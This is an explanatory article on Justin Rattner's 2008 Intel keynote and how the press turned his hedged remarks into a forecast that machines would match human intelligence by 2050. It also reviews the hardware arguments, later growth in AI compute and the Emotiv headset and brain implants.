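# Intel CTO Justin Rattner's 2008 forecast that machines could match human intelligence by 2050

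## What Rattner and Intel said in August 2008, and how the press reported it

On 21 August 2008 Justin Rattner, chief technology officer (CTO) of the chip maker Intel, gave the closing keynote at the Intel Developer Forum (IDF), the company's conference for hardware and software developers, in San Francisco. He spoke about the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people. Intel (2008) announced the speech under the headline "Intel CTO Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050". Technology reporters in several countries reported this as a forecast that machines would equal or overtake human intelligence by the middle of the century.

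Rattner was an engineer by training and career. According to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Justin R. Rattner*, he joined Intel in 1973, became its first principal engineer in 1979, and ran its research laboratories as CTO from 2006 to 2013. He was best known for his work on parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. These included ASCI Red, the first computer to sustain a trillion operations a second and the fastest in the world from 1996 to 2000.

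The idea he took up in the speech was several decades old. Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, a blog post from the following week, traces it to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one and start an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, named this event the singularity in 1993 and expected it within thirty years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2045 in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), based on the steady growth of computing power. Rattner used the word more narrowly, for the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and did not discuss what the machines might do to themselves afterwards.

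### The July interview and the keynote

Rattner was talking about a span of forty years because Intel turned 40 in July 2008. That month he gave an interview to the trade publication Computerworld, whose reporter summed up his vision as a time when human and machine intelligence have begun to merge. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that the lines between the two would start to blur "perhaps as early as 2012". The examples were tiny machines that repair organs from inside the body, sensors that monitor blood sugar, robots good enough to be companions, and more lifelike virtual worlds. Rattner spoke of computers that would react to voices, gestures and touch, and eventually to thoughts. He had no doubt that technology would "bring these two unique and distinct forms of intelligence together". The year 2050 appears once in the article, as the date by which most aspects of daily life will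 be very different. Neither Rattner nor the reporter mentions machines overtaking people.

In his keynote a month later, Rattner did go that far. Intel's *Press Kit* (2008) gives its title as "Crossing the Chasm between Humans and Machines", and Intel issued a transcript along with the slides. In *Justin Rattner keynote transcript*, he tells the audience that he would rather look forward forty years than back, and that in that future "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence". He asks whether this sounds almost too fantastic to believe and plays a video of Kurzweil. He then says that the singularity "might be only a few decades away", because technology advances exponentially rather than linearly.

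He then worked upwards from components, starting with transistors and whether silicon could keep improving for another forty years. He moved on to chips that signal with light, radios small and cheap enough to put in every object, and wireless power. Alanson Sample, a graduate student working at Intel for the summer, lit a bulb by sending about 60 watts through the air between two coils about two feet apart, at roughly 75% efficiency. Half the keynote had now passed, and Rattner joked about this, asking whether the talk was supposed to be about human and machine intelligence coming together.

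The second half of the talk was closer to its title. Two robots, one that collected coffee mugs and one that reached for an apple, illustrated machines becoming more like people. A headset that picks up electrical signals from the scalp illustrated people becoming more like machines. The last demonstration was of "programmable matter", tiny robots meant to cling together and change shape as a group. Nobody presented a program that reasoned, learned a subject or held a conversation, although most people would have assumed the talk was about machines' ability to reason.

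Rattner ended with his boldest claim of the morning. He said Intel was "making steady progress toward Ray Kurzweil's singularity", and that humans and machines were moving closer together, "to ultimately reach that point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". He presented this as his own view of where things were heading, not merely as Kurzweil's opinion, but he gave no date beyond "ultimately". When he mentioned forty years, he attributed the belief to "many people", and he used "might" when giving his own view of the timing.

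### Where the year 2050 came from

The year 2050 does not appear in the transcript. The transcript leaves out the videos, so a date could have appeared on screen, but Rattner did not say it on stage. Forty years from August 2008 is 2048. Intel seems to have rounded up, or to have used the same round year that Computerworld had used in July.

In the press release's headline, the gap between humans and machines "will close by 2050", but in the first sentence Intel has technology that is only bringing man and machine "much closer together by 2050". The "gap" looks like a plainer word for the "chasm" in the keynote's title, and is just as ambiguous. It could mean that machines are less intelligent than people, or that people and machines have trouble communicating. Most of the release concerns wireless power, shape-changing devices, robots and the headset. Only one sentence, a quotation from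 Rattner, is about machines that think better than people do. He supposedly said that "there is speculation that we may be approaching an inflection point", with technology accelerating exponentially, and that machines "could even overtake humans in their ability to reason" at some "not so distant" date.

This became the best-known quotation from the event, but it is not in the transcript either. Companies often write quotations for a release in advance, and a small discrepancy suggests that Intel did so here. In the release, Randy Breen, a product executive at the headset's maker, Emotiv Systems, joins Rattner on stage. In the transcript, it is Emotiv's president, Tan Le. Whoever drafted the release probably worked from a plan of the keynote. Rattner may well have approved the quotation, which fits his views. It is also hedged throughout: unnamed people speculate, the inflection point "may"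 be near, machines "could" overtake, and the time is only "not so distant".

Rattner explained his expectations more clearly to the BBC. Shiels's *The dawn of intelligent machines* quotes him as saying that one of the most likely developments of the next forty years was that "machine and human intelligence will come much closer together". He then explained that people and machines would get much better at communicating with each other, as he had said in the July interview. This prediction is about interfaces, and it could come true even if machines remain much less intelligent than their users.

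Three predictions were in circulation. Rattner confidently predicted that human and machine intelligence would come closer together over forty years. Intel's headline naturally reads as a prediction that machines will match human intelligence, if the "gap" it mentions is one of intelligence. At the end of the keynote, Rattner said that machines will surpass human intelligence, but he gave no year. The prediction that machines will match human intelligence by 2050 depends on Intel's date and on that reading of "gap", and Rattner did not make it in the transcript or in the remarks that Computerworld and the BBC quoted.

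### What reporters made of it

Many reporters worked at least partly from the press release. The "There is speculation" sentence appears in Computerworld's *Intel sees future with shape-shifting robots, wireless power*, in the BBC story and in Smalley's *Rattner* (2008), a report for the hardware site bit-tech. Parts of it appear in Tom's Hardware's *IDF 2008* (2008), in TechRadar's *Robots to be more intelligent than humans in 40 years* and in a TechNewsWorld report. In *Intel demonstrates wireless power*, for the site HEXUS, Bicheno (2008) wrote that Rattner opened the keynote with the sentence, but the transcript shows that he opened with different words.

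Other reports quoted remarks made on stage. They include IT Pro's *IDF 2008* (2008), TechCentral.ie's *Intel predicts AI within forty years* (2008), and a CNET report by Stephen Shankland, which was excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Meme that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence gathers support*. The table shows which prediction each of them, and Intel itself, presented.

| Source | Prediction | Wording | Time given |
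|---|---|---|---|
| Shiels, quoting Rattner to the BBC | Closer | The two intelligences "come much closer together" | Next 40 years |
| Intel, first sentence of the release | Closer | Man and machine "much closer together" | By 2050 |
| Intel, headline | Match, on one reading | The gap "will close" | By 2050 |
| TechNewsWorld | Match, on one reading | An evolution that "closes the gap" | By 2050 |
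| Computerworld | Nearly match | The "intelligence gap" will "largely close" | By 2050 |
| Tom's Hardware | Match, then surpass | The "reasoning gap" could close | By 2050 for the gap |
| Shiels, opening of the BBC story | Surpass | Machines "could surpass the peak of human intelligence" | By 2050 |
| Smalley, bit-tech | Surpass | Robots "could be more intelligent than us" | By 2050 |
| TechRadar, headline | Surpass | Robots "to be more intelligent than humans" | In 40 years |
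| TechCentral.ie | Surpass | People will create computers "smarter than themselves" | Within 40 years |
| CNET, as excerpted by the Foresight Institute | Surpass | Computers "will become smarter than humans" | "Impending" |
| IT Pro | Surpass by a wide margin | AI that "far outpaces our own" | Within many people's lifetimes |

Some of the changes came from adding a single word. Intel's headline refers to a gap between humans and machines without specifying what kind. Computerworld called it an "intelligence gap" and Tom's Hardware a "reasoning gap", and both additions settle the ambiguity in favour of the more striking claim. Computerworld also wrote that Rattner had already said in July that the intelligence gap should become "awfully narrow" within forty years. The July article, as printed in the magazine's New Zealand edition, is about merging and blurring and does not mention a gap.

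The BBC story contains two of the predictions. Its opening sentence cites Rattner for the claim that machines could surpass the peak of human intelligence by 2050, a forecast he had not given the BBC. Two paragraphs later, Rattner himself talks about human and machine intelligence coming closer together.

TechCentral.ie made a different mistake and misquoted Rattner as saying that "machines from Intel will surpass human intelligence". The transcript has "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence", and the reporter may have misheard "machine intelligence" as something to do with Intel. The change turns other people's belief about machines in general into Rattner's own flat prediction about Intel's products. There is good reason to trust the transcript here, because IT Pro independently quoted the sentence with "many people think" in it. The TechCentral.ie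 report also says that a planned chip would use 20 lasers to carry a terabit of data a second. The transcript has 25 lasers at 40 gigabits each, and 20 at that rate would fall short of a terabit. techpartner.news' *Intel predicts AI within forty years* carried the same text as TechCentral.ie, under Iain Thomson's byline, so the two articles count as one source.

Few reporters treated the forecast very seriously. Shankland began his CNET report by hoping that Intel had "warned the Luddites and pessimists away at the door". The Register (2008) described a "still unscared audience" and wondered when the headset would start sending information back into the wearer's brain. Smalley called the prospect "rather distressing" and imagined the apple-grabbing robot going for his neck, while Bicheno thought of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Tom's Hardware was more sober. It found it "rather controversial"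 to pitch computers that reason better than people, and considered wireless power much more attainable.

Some of the press also saw the wirelessly powered light bulb as the real news. AFP's *Intel cuts electric cords with wireless power system* (2008) was nearly all about the bulb and mentioned 2050 in a single sentence. The BBC ran a separate article on the technology, *An end to spaghetti power cables*, in which Shiels (2008) reported Rattner's admission that it was at least five years from reality. David Wood was among those who took the larger subject of machine intelligence seriously. He called it hugely important, though he thought software was the biggest unknown and Rattner had hardly touched on it.

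Accounts published after the conference continued to drop the qualifications. On 29 August, KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) introduced Rattner as someone "who thinks the gap between humans and machines will close by 2050", presenting Intel's headline from eight days earlier as his personal opinion. The following summer he appeared at the Computer History Museum in California. The museum's notice for the event, *Into the Future* (2009), follows Intel's press release almost word for word, but attributes to Rattner a view that Intel had reported only as speculation. It says "Rattner believes" what Intel had introduced with "There is speculation that we may be approaching an inflection point".

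Rattner eventually used the word "match" in September 2009, thirteen months after the keynote. He told the trade publication Network World that machines would show human-like abilities in more and more areas, particularly perception, though not to the extent that people do. He then said it was "not inconceivable" that machines would match human intelligence "at some point, assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs", but gave no year. In ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* (2009), the columnist Michael S. Malone wrote that Rattner had hedged "about six different ways" and complained that publications had made headlines of the remark anyway. The Kurzweil Library's *Machines could ultimately match human intelligence, says Intel CTO* (2009) quoted the end of Rattner's sentence but left out the condition about advances and breakthroughs.

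## The hardware argument, from the keynote to the Singularity Summit

Rattner's argument in the keynote, which he never set out step by step, was that computing power grows exponentially and could keep doing so for forty more years, because another chip technology takes over whenever one reaches its limit. By then machines would have enough computing power to match human intelligence, and later to pass it. Rattner spent roughly the first quarter of the keynote on evidence that chips could keep improving. He said very little about why a powerful enough computer would also be intelligent, and critics of such forecasts mostly attacked that step.

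The claim of exponential growth comes from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the interval to about two years, and many writers use 18 months. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one case of his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies improve exponentially and that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he counts four "paradigms" of computing before the integrated circuit, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. He finds a trillion-fold increase in computation per dollar over a century, with no visible dip for wars or the Great Depression. Because Kurzweil measures calculations per dollar rather than components per chip, his trend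 could continue even if Moore's law slowed.

### Rattner's case for forty more years

In the keynote Rattner asked when silicon would "run out of gas", and described how it had recently come close. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, starts or stops a current through a channel beneath it. A layer of insulation separates the gate from the channel. As engineers shrank transistors, this layer became only a few atoms thick and current leaked through it. For its 45-nanometre chips, which went on sale in late 2007, Intel replaced the usual silicon dioxide with a hafnium compound that has a higher dielectric constant. A thicker layer of this material gives the gate the same control with much less leakage. Intel also made the gate from metal instead of silicon. Rattner said the change had kept Moore's law "right on schedule".

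Mike Garner, who managed Intel's research on new materials, then described what might come next. The nearest option was the tri-gate transistor, whose channel stands up from the chip's surface so that the gate can wrap around three sides of it. Garner expected it to be faster, leak less current and take up less room. He also mentioned that a channel on the surface could be made of indium gallium arsenide instead of silicon. Electrons move faster in this compound semiconductor, and at lower voltages. More distant possibilities were carbon nanotubes, graphene, and devices that would represent a 0 or a 1 by an electron's spin, a magnetic property, instead of by electric charge.

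Garner was more cautious than the morning's theme. He thought CMOS, the standard way of building silicon transistors, would "still be a workhorse for many years", with newer devices added on top of it. Intel had only candidates for a successor in 2008, and Garner said anyone looking beyond CMOS was back in the 1940s, "trying to invent the new transistor".

Fast transistors are of little use if data cannot reach them quickly, and pushing electrons through wires at higher speeds takes more power and produces more heat. Intel's alternative was silicon photonics, which carries data as light. Brian Koch, a researcher from the University of California at Santa Barbara, demonstrated a laser one millimetre long, in which a piece of indium phosphide emits light into a silicon channel. The first version had used the edges of the chip as mirrors. Koch's had its mirrors on the chip, so Intel could put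 many lasers side by side, each with its own wavelength and its own modulator, the part that encodes data in the beam. The laser on stage sent 3.2 gigabits a second, but separate modulators had already reached 40. Twenty-five lasers at that rate would make a link of one terabit, a trillion bits, a second. (The transcript has "gigabytes" and "terabyte" in places, which would be eight times as much.)

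All this made a decent case for continued hardware progress over the next ten years. In a 2007 interview with ITBusiness.ca, Rattner had said Intel could never see further ahead than that. This did not worry him, because at the end of every ten years engineers had been able to see another ten. He thought charge-based electronics might reach its end in 10, 15 or 20 years, and that spin-based electronics might replace it. A forty-year forecast depends on this pattern repeating four times, mostly with technologies nobody had yet made to work.

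Moore did not expect his law to hold indefinitely. At IDF in September 2007, he said that any physical thing growing exponentially comes to an end, according to Fortune's *Live Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum* (2007). eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing* reports that he gave his law perhaps 10 to 15 years. The physicist Theodore Modis, cited in Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, argues that growth that looks exponential often turns out to follow an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens under a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so it is impossible to tell from forty years of good fit how far away the ceiling is. Kurzweil's law allows for ceilings but assumes that a new technology is always ready in time to take over.

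### Where the doublings would lead

Rattner gave no calculation, so this one is a reconstruction. If computing power doubles every two years, it doubles 20 times in 40 years and grows by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. With a doubling every 18 months, there are nearly 27 doublings in the same period, and the factor is about a hundred million.

Forecasting a date also requires estimates of the computing power needed and the power of existing machines. Kurzweil (2007) estimated that a functional simulation of the whole brain would need between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations a second, and preferred the higher figure. In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a set of essays from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the science writer John Horgan reached the same figure by multiplying a quadrillion (10^15) synapses, the connections between neurons, by an average of ten signals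 a second. A good desktop processor of 2008 performed about 5 × 10^10 calculations a second, while the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Roadrunner, had just passed 10^15.

| Starting machine in mid-2008 | Doubling time | Reaches 10^14 | Reaches 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop chip | Two years | 2030 | 2043 |
| Desktop chip | 18 months | 2024 | 2034 |
| Supercomputer | Two years | Already passed | 2015 |
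| Supercomputer | 18 months | Already passed | 2013 |

Starting from the desktop chip, with the slower doubling and the higher target, gives a date near Kurzweil's 2045 and Intel's 2050. Starting from the supercomputer instead makes the date 28 years earlier. The target is as uncertain as the starting point. Horgan quotes the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes, and that its power could be many orders of magnitude greater than Kurzweil's figure. If computing power doubles every two years, each extra factor of a thousand in the target delays the date by twenty years.

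Kurzweil had noted that two Japanese projects were aiming for 10^16 calculations per second in 2010, and Japan's K computer reached that speed in November 2011. Nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Either Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed was too low, or computing power alone was not enough.

### Rattner at the Singularity Summit

Rattner returned to the subject on 25 October 2008 at the Singularity Summit, in the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran the event. Its announcement, which KurzweilAI relayed, credited him with the 2050 date from Intel's headline. TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* put attendance at about 500. Many attendees already believed in the singularity, but Rattner kept some distance, saying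 he felt "like an accidental tourist".

Wood (2008) reported in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that Rattner's talk was titled "Countdown to Singularity", with a subtitle about innovation at Intel that describes the talk better. Rattner described breakthroughs that would probably keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, then listed ideas for extending it further. The year 2020 was only twelve years away, about as far ahead as he had told ITBusiness.ca Intel could see, and thirty years short of 2050. Grossman (2008), in the Guardian report *Will machines outsmart man?*, nevertheless gave Rattner's date for the singularity as "before 2050", without quoting him.

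Grossman did quote Rattner's most surprising remark, that "in some sense" Moore's law "ended last year". Rattner meant silicon-gate CMOS, the kind of transistor that Intel had given up at 45 nanometres. He said Intel's engineers had managed to "reinvent the CMOS transistor using new materials". In August he had presented the same change as proof that Moore's law was on schedule. Now he described it as the end of one technology and the start of another, which fits Kurzweil's history of paradigms more neatly. The comparison is a stretch, because in that history vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced tubes, while Intel had changed two materials in a transistor that otherwise worked as before. Rattner still concluded that "the arc of Moore's law brings the singularity ever closer."

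In part of the talk, Rattner said he wanted to replace the few remaining analogue parts in radios with digital equivalents, which he called a necessary step towards 7 trillion radios, an average of a thousand per person. In the keynote, Jan Rabaey, an engineering professor at Berkeley, had predicted the same number per person for about 2018. A reader asked Wood whether a shortage of wireless spectrum could hold back the singularity, and Wood replied that the talk had not covered this. Sonia Arrison, TechNewsWorld's columnist, thought it one of the best talks of the day. She also mentions programmable matter, and transistors that react to the chemical structure of a molecule and might one day let doctors sequence genes in their offices. The talk surveyed work in Intel's laboratories but again did not include a program that reasons.

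### From computing power to intelligence

Wood admired Rattner's understanding of semiconductors but had doubts about software. After the keynote, Wood had cited Wirth's law, the complaint that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, and warned that faster machines only postpone the failure of an algorithm that scales badly. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a computer made a million times as fast by forty years of Moore's law could handle only 20 more items.

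Better algorithms can matter more than better machines. Wood repeated a calculation by Geordie Rose, of the quantum computing company D-Wave, about factoring a 75-digit number. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer of 2007, would need ten years with an algorithm from 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer of 1977, would need three years with an algorithm from 2007. Wood wrote that, with the right breakthrough, existing computers might already be powerful enough for machine intelligence. He later reported a related argument by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn about a "hardware overhang". As Wood explained it, computers keep improving while researchers search for the right algorithm, so whoever finds it will have a great deal of spare computing power to run it on. On this view, hardware trends are little help in predicting when the discovery will come, but they make its effects more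 sudden.

At the Summit, Horgan raised the software question, asking Kurzweil whether the "neural code" behind human reasoning would run on anything other than a brain. Kurzweil did not answer this, replying, according to Grossman, that the key to the singularity was "amplifying intelligence" and that a machine with emotional intelligence would eventually convince people it was conscious. Neuroscientists did not know what the code was. As Horgan explained in his IEEE Spectrum essay, the brain might carry information in how often neurons fire, in the exact timing of their signals, or in the synchronised firing of large groups. A figure of 10^16 signals a second does not show what the signals mean. Dharmendra Modha of IBM, another speaker, had simulated a network on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, but he cautioned that any such simulation was a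 kind of "cartoon".

Moore was also a sceptic, though for a different reason. In a 2008 interview quoted at length in Future Timeline's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023), he said he did not believe the singularity was likely, "at least for a long time", and admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. He said human evolution had produced much more than intellect, including hands that manipulate things, and he did not see how machines would reach that level of complexity. Critics of the singularity often quote him, but he allowed that machines might become "intellectually more capable than humans" and still fall short of that complexity. Moore's reservations are barely relevant to Rattner's forecast, which claimed only that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence.

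In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann challenged the extrapolation itself. He argued that Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. He therefore considered it a record of the industry's effort rather than a law of nature, and the industry had never denied that physical limits would stop it. Believers in the singularity extended the curve indefinitely, then applied it to biology and the study of the mind. Nordmann's example was the "lab on a chip", which takes ever more measurements from a drop of blood, although doctors already had more data than they could use. Progress was limited by understanding, which did not double every two years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained similarly in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil saw curves like Moore's law everywhere.

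Nordmann's other argument is weaker. He wrote that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, had seen more important inventions than he had. That may be true, but it concerns technology's effect on people's lives, and Rattner's argument depends only on growth in computing. When Horgan listed fields that had stagnated, such as nuclear fusion and cancer treatment, Kurzweil similarly replied that only technologies that become information technologies grow exponentially. But even Vinge told the Summit that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed", and recommended planning for several scenarios instead.

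### What happened to the hardware

Intel announced tri-gate transistors in May 2011 and began selling them the next year, and the rest of the industry adopted the design. In 2025 Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started mass production of the next design, in which the gate surrounds the channel. In Strategic News Service's *The Future of Chipped Intelligence*, also from May 2011, Rattner was enthusiastic about building upwards and about silicon as a base for other materials. Compound semiconductors, carbon nanotubes and spin have not displaced silicon in mainstream processors, though spin has a small market in memory chips. Silicon photonics took longer than Rattner hoped. He had told ITBusiness.ca to expect products in 2010 or 2011, but Intel didn't start shipping its 100-gigabit transceivers until 2016. Processors still use CMOS in 2026, as Garner expected.

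Moore's law slowed but did not stop. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's new generations of chips were arriving closer to every two and a half years than every two, and the next generation then arrived about three years late. An Intel desktop processor from late 2008 had 731 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI processor from 2024, consists of two pieces of silicon, each with 104 billion transistors, or about 140 times as many as the Intel chip. That is a doubling every two and a quarter years, but each piece is also about three times the size of Intel's chip, so the number of transistors per unit of area doubled roughly every three years.

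Supercomputers came closer to Rattner's expectations. In the 2009 interview with Network World, reposted by a blogger in *Intel CTO* (elizabethpatterson9877, 2010), he said an exaflop machine, which performs 10^18 calculations a second, could be running in the second half of the 2010s if governments paid for it. With 2009 technology, it would have needed a 500-megawatt power station, and he wanted the industry to reduce this to tens of megawatts. The American supercomputer Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022, using about 21 megawatts.

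Computing for AI grew much faster than Moore's law. As Rattner had explained to ITBusiness.ca, heat was already preventing Intel from speeding up single processors as it had before, so it put several on each chip. Graphics processors took this much further, with hundreds and later thousands of simple units calculating at once. A graphics card of 2008 managed about 10^12 calculations a second. By Nvidia's figures, the Blackwell chips that AI companies were installing in 2025 manage about 2 × 10^15, which puts a single chip inside Kurzweil's range for the brain. Speed thus doubled about every 18 months, partly because AI programs can use less precise 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Nvidia rates its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 5 × 10^16, but with 4-bit numbers.

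Developers also bought far more chips. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet, which set off the present boom in neural networks, needed about 5 × 10^17 calculations to train, on two graphics cards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, needed about 5 × 10^26. This is a billion-fold increase in 13 years, while Moore's law alone would have given about a 90-fold increase. The chips were some 600 times as fast, and most of the rest came from using up to 200,000 of them and running them for longer. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. Nordmann had said that the industry's spending sustained Moore's law, and much heavier spending on AI made training computation grow far faster than that law.

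All this computing power became useful because researchers found a way around the software objection without deciphering the brain. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The basic method dates from the 1980s, so AlexNet was largely a case of old theory succeeding on new machines, the reverse of Geordie Rose's example. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about a tenth, if developers divide it well between a larger model and more data. Rattner's argument had lacked any such link between hardware and ability. But the power law is an observed regularity,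 and lower error in predicting text is not the same as human intelligence.

Wood (2010) wrote that settling when human-level AI would arrive required an estimate of progress in software as well as Moore's law. Epoch AI produced such an estimate for language models in 2024, finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

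## The argument from brain interfaces and robots

Rattner's second argument, spread over the last four demonstrations of the keynote, was that people and machines would converge. Robots would gain human senses and skills, and people would connect directly to machines. He suggested that these links would give people abilities beyond the five senses.

### The bandwidth premise

He argued for direct links with a comparison he credited to Kurzweil's video. Machines already exchanged data "at billions of bits per second", and he wondered how people could begin to communicate at that rate.

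A one-gigabit network link carries about 75 million times as much information per second as speech. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at 160 words a minute, which at five letters a word is about 13 bits a second.

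A faster link out of the brain might not help much, though. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology compared typing, video games, feats of memory and other skilled tasks, and calculated that people manage about 10 bits a second in all of them. If people cannot decide what to say any faster than this, nearly all of the link's capacity would go unused.

A faster link between a person and a machine also would not make the machine more intelligent. Kurzweil had argued that fast communication helps machines because one can copy what another has learned, but this advantage does not involve people. Rattner's best support comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, which listed several routes to the singularity, including an interface so close that its user could be considered superhumanly intelligent. On that route, a person with a machine surpasses a person without one,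 whereas Rattner's singularity needed the machine itself to surpass people. An interface could confirm only the prediction he gave the BBC, that people and machines would come closer together.

### Emotiv's headset

Rattner invited Tan Le of Emotiv and a player called Zack, who wore the company's EPOC headset, to show what "mind control" might look like. The headset measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Intel said it had 16 sensors and more than 30 "detections" of facial expressions, emotions and intended actions. Fourteen of the sensors record signals and the other two are references.

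Zack made a scary face to drive away some spirits in a game, while the sky changed colour to match the software's estimate of his mood. He lifted a rock by thinking about lifting it, but struggled to repair a broken bridge, which required holding the same thought for longer. Rattner told him to focus, then assured the audience that he had seen it work. Zack pointed out that he was using the force "in front of 4,000 people". Le soon said "It's done" and moved on, though the transcript doesn't make clear whether she meant the bridge or the demonstration. Gizmodo's *Emotiv Epoc Mind Reading Controller Delayed For Not Reading Minds Very Well* gives a first-hand account of "a glitchy gaming failure" at the forum. Emotiv later blamed interference from other wireless transmitters, according to The Register's *Thought-operated game controller delayed* (2008). Le had answered "Yes, absolutely" when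 Rattner suggested that the headset would make a stocking stuffer that Christmas.

Scalp sensors detect the combined activity of large groups of neurons, not single ones. The skull blurs these signals, which measure 10 to 100 millionths of a volt. They are enough to distinguish some broad states, such as drowsiness, and to detect the brain's response to a flash or a tone if the software can average many repetitions, but not to read the content of a thought. The EPOC's software recorded a user's signals while he concentrated on an action such as lifting, then checked for a similar pattern, without recognising the idea of lifting itself. A nervous player could therefore easily fail to reproduce the pattern.

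Muscles in the face and scalp also produce electrical signals. Between 20 and 100 hertz, these can be 10 to 200 times as large as the brain's, especially at the sides of the head, according to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. In Scientific American's *Head Games*, Ethan Buch of the US National Institute of Mental Health suspected that the headset detected facial expressions mostly from muscles, and Le agreed that some of its detections worked that way. Zack's scary face therefore probably had little to do with reading his brain. In *Steering a Tractor by Means of an EMG-Based Human-Machine Interface*, engineers later deliberately used these signals, with an EPOC on the driver's head.

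Emotiv missed its Christmas 2008 target for releasing its headset. It then set the launch for 21 December 2009, at $299 (Slashdot, *Brain-Control Gaming Headset Launching Dec. 21*, 2009). Only Americans could buy the headset until November 2011, when Emotiv (2011) announced worldwide sales.

Independent researchers found that the Emotiv EPOC headset did record brain signals, though not as well as laboratory equipment. In *Performance of the Emotiv Epoc headset for P300-based applications*, Duvinage, Castermans and colleagues (2013) tested nine people with an EPOC and with a medical system costing at least 40 times as much. Each person looked at one of four letters while rows and columns flashed. About 300 milliseconds after the chosen letter flashes, the brain produces a characteristic wave, which the software used to identify the letter. With the EPOC, everyone scored far above the 25% expected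 from guessing, even while walking on a treadmill. Muscle signals could not explain this, because the flashes were not synchronised with the walkers' steps. The medical system was still significantly better, by 0.47 standard deviations when people sat and 1.05 when they walked, though both figures are rough because only nine people took part. The researchers considered the EPOC suitable for games but not for controlling an artificial limb.

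Badcock, Mousikou and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of the Emotiv EPOC® EEG gaming system*, fitted 21 adults with an EPOC and a laboratory EEG system at the same time and played them hundreds of tones. The similarity between the two systems' average waveforms ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, where 1 means identical. For the brain's reaction to an unexpected tone, which is a fainter signal, it was 0.44.

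These experiments measured involuntary responses, whereas Zack had to produce a signal at will. *Empirical Evaluation Of The Emotiv Epoc Bci Headset*, a closer test of what he did, found that the EPOC distinguished pairs of mental actions significantly better than chance, and that it improved with training. Reliable control is harder. For *Consumer-grade EEG devices* (2016), Maskeliunas, Damasevicius and colleagues asked ten people to concentrate, relax and blink. The EPOC recognised more than 75% of blinks, but its readings of attention varied too much to be a good control signal. They also note that 20–30% of people do markedly worse than others with brain-computer interfaces, for reasons nobody fully understands.

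The EPOC's market turned out to be laboratories. The headset appears in 40% of the publications analysed in the review *Past, Present, and Future of EEG-Based BCI Applications*, and Emotiv has sold a successor, the $999 EPOC X, for "professional-grade brain data". Headsets of this kind have not replaced the keyboard or the game controller. In 2025 Meta began selling smart glasses with a wristband that turns small finger movements into commands, but the band reads signals from muscles in the forearm, not from the brain.

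### Implants and ordinary speech

Interfaces that use electrodes inside the brain, which can record individual neurons, have advanced far more. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he intends, and a language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

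Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the cables and start the computers. When he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, his speed rose to about 50 words a minute and the accuracy fell to 96.5%. In everyday use, he rated 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct.

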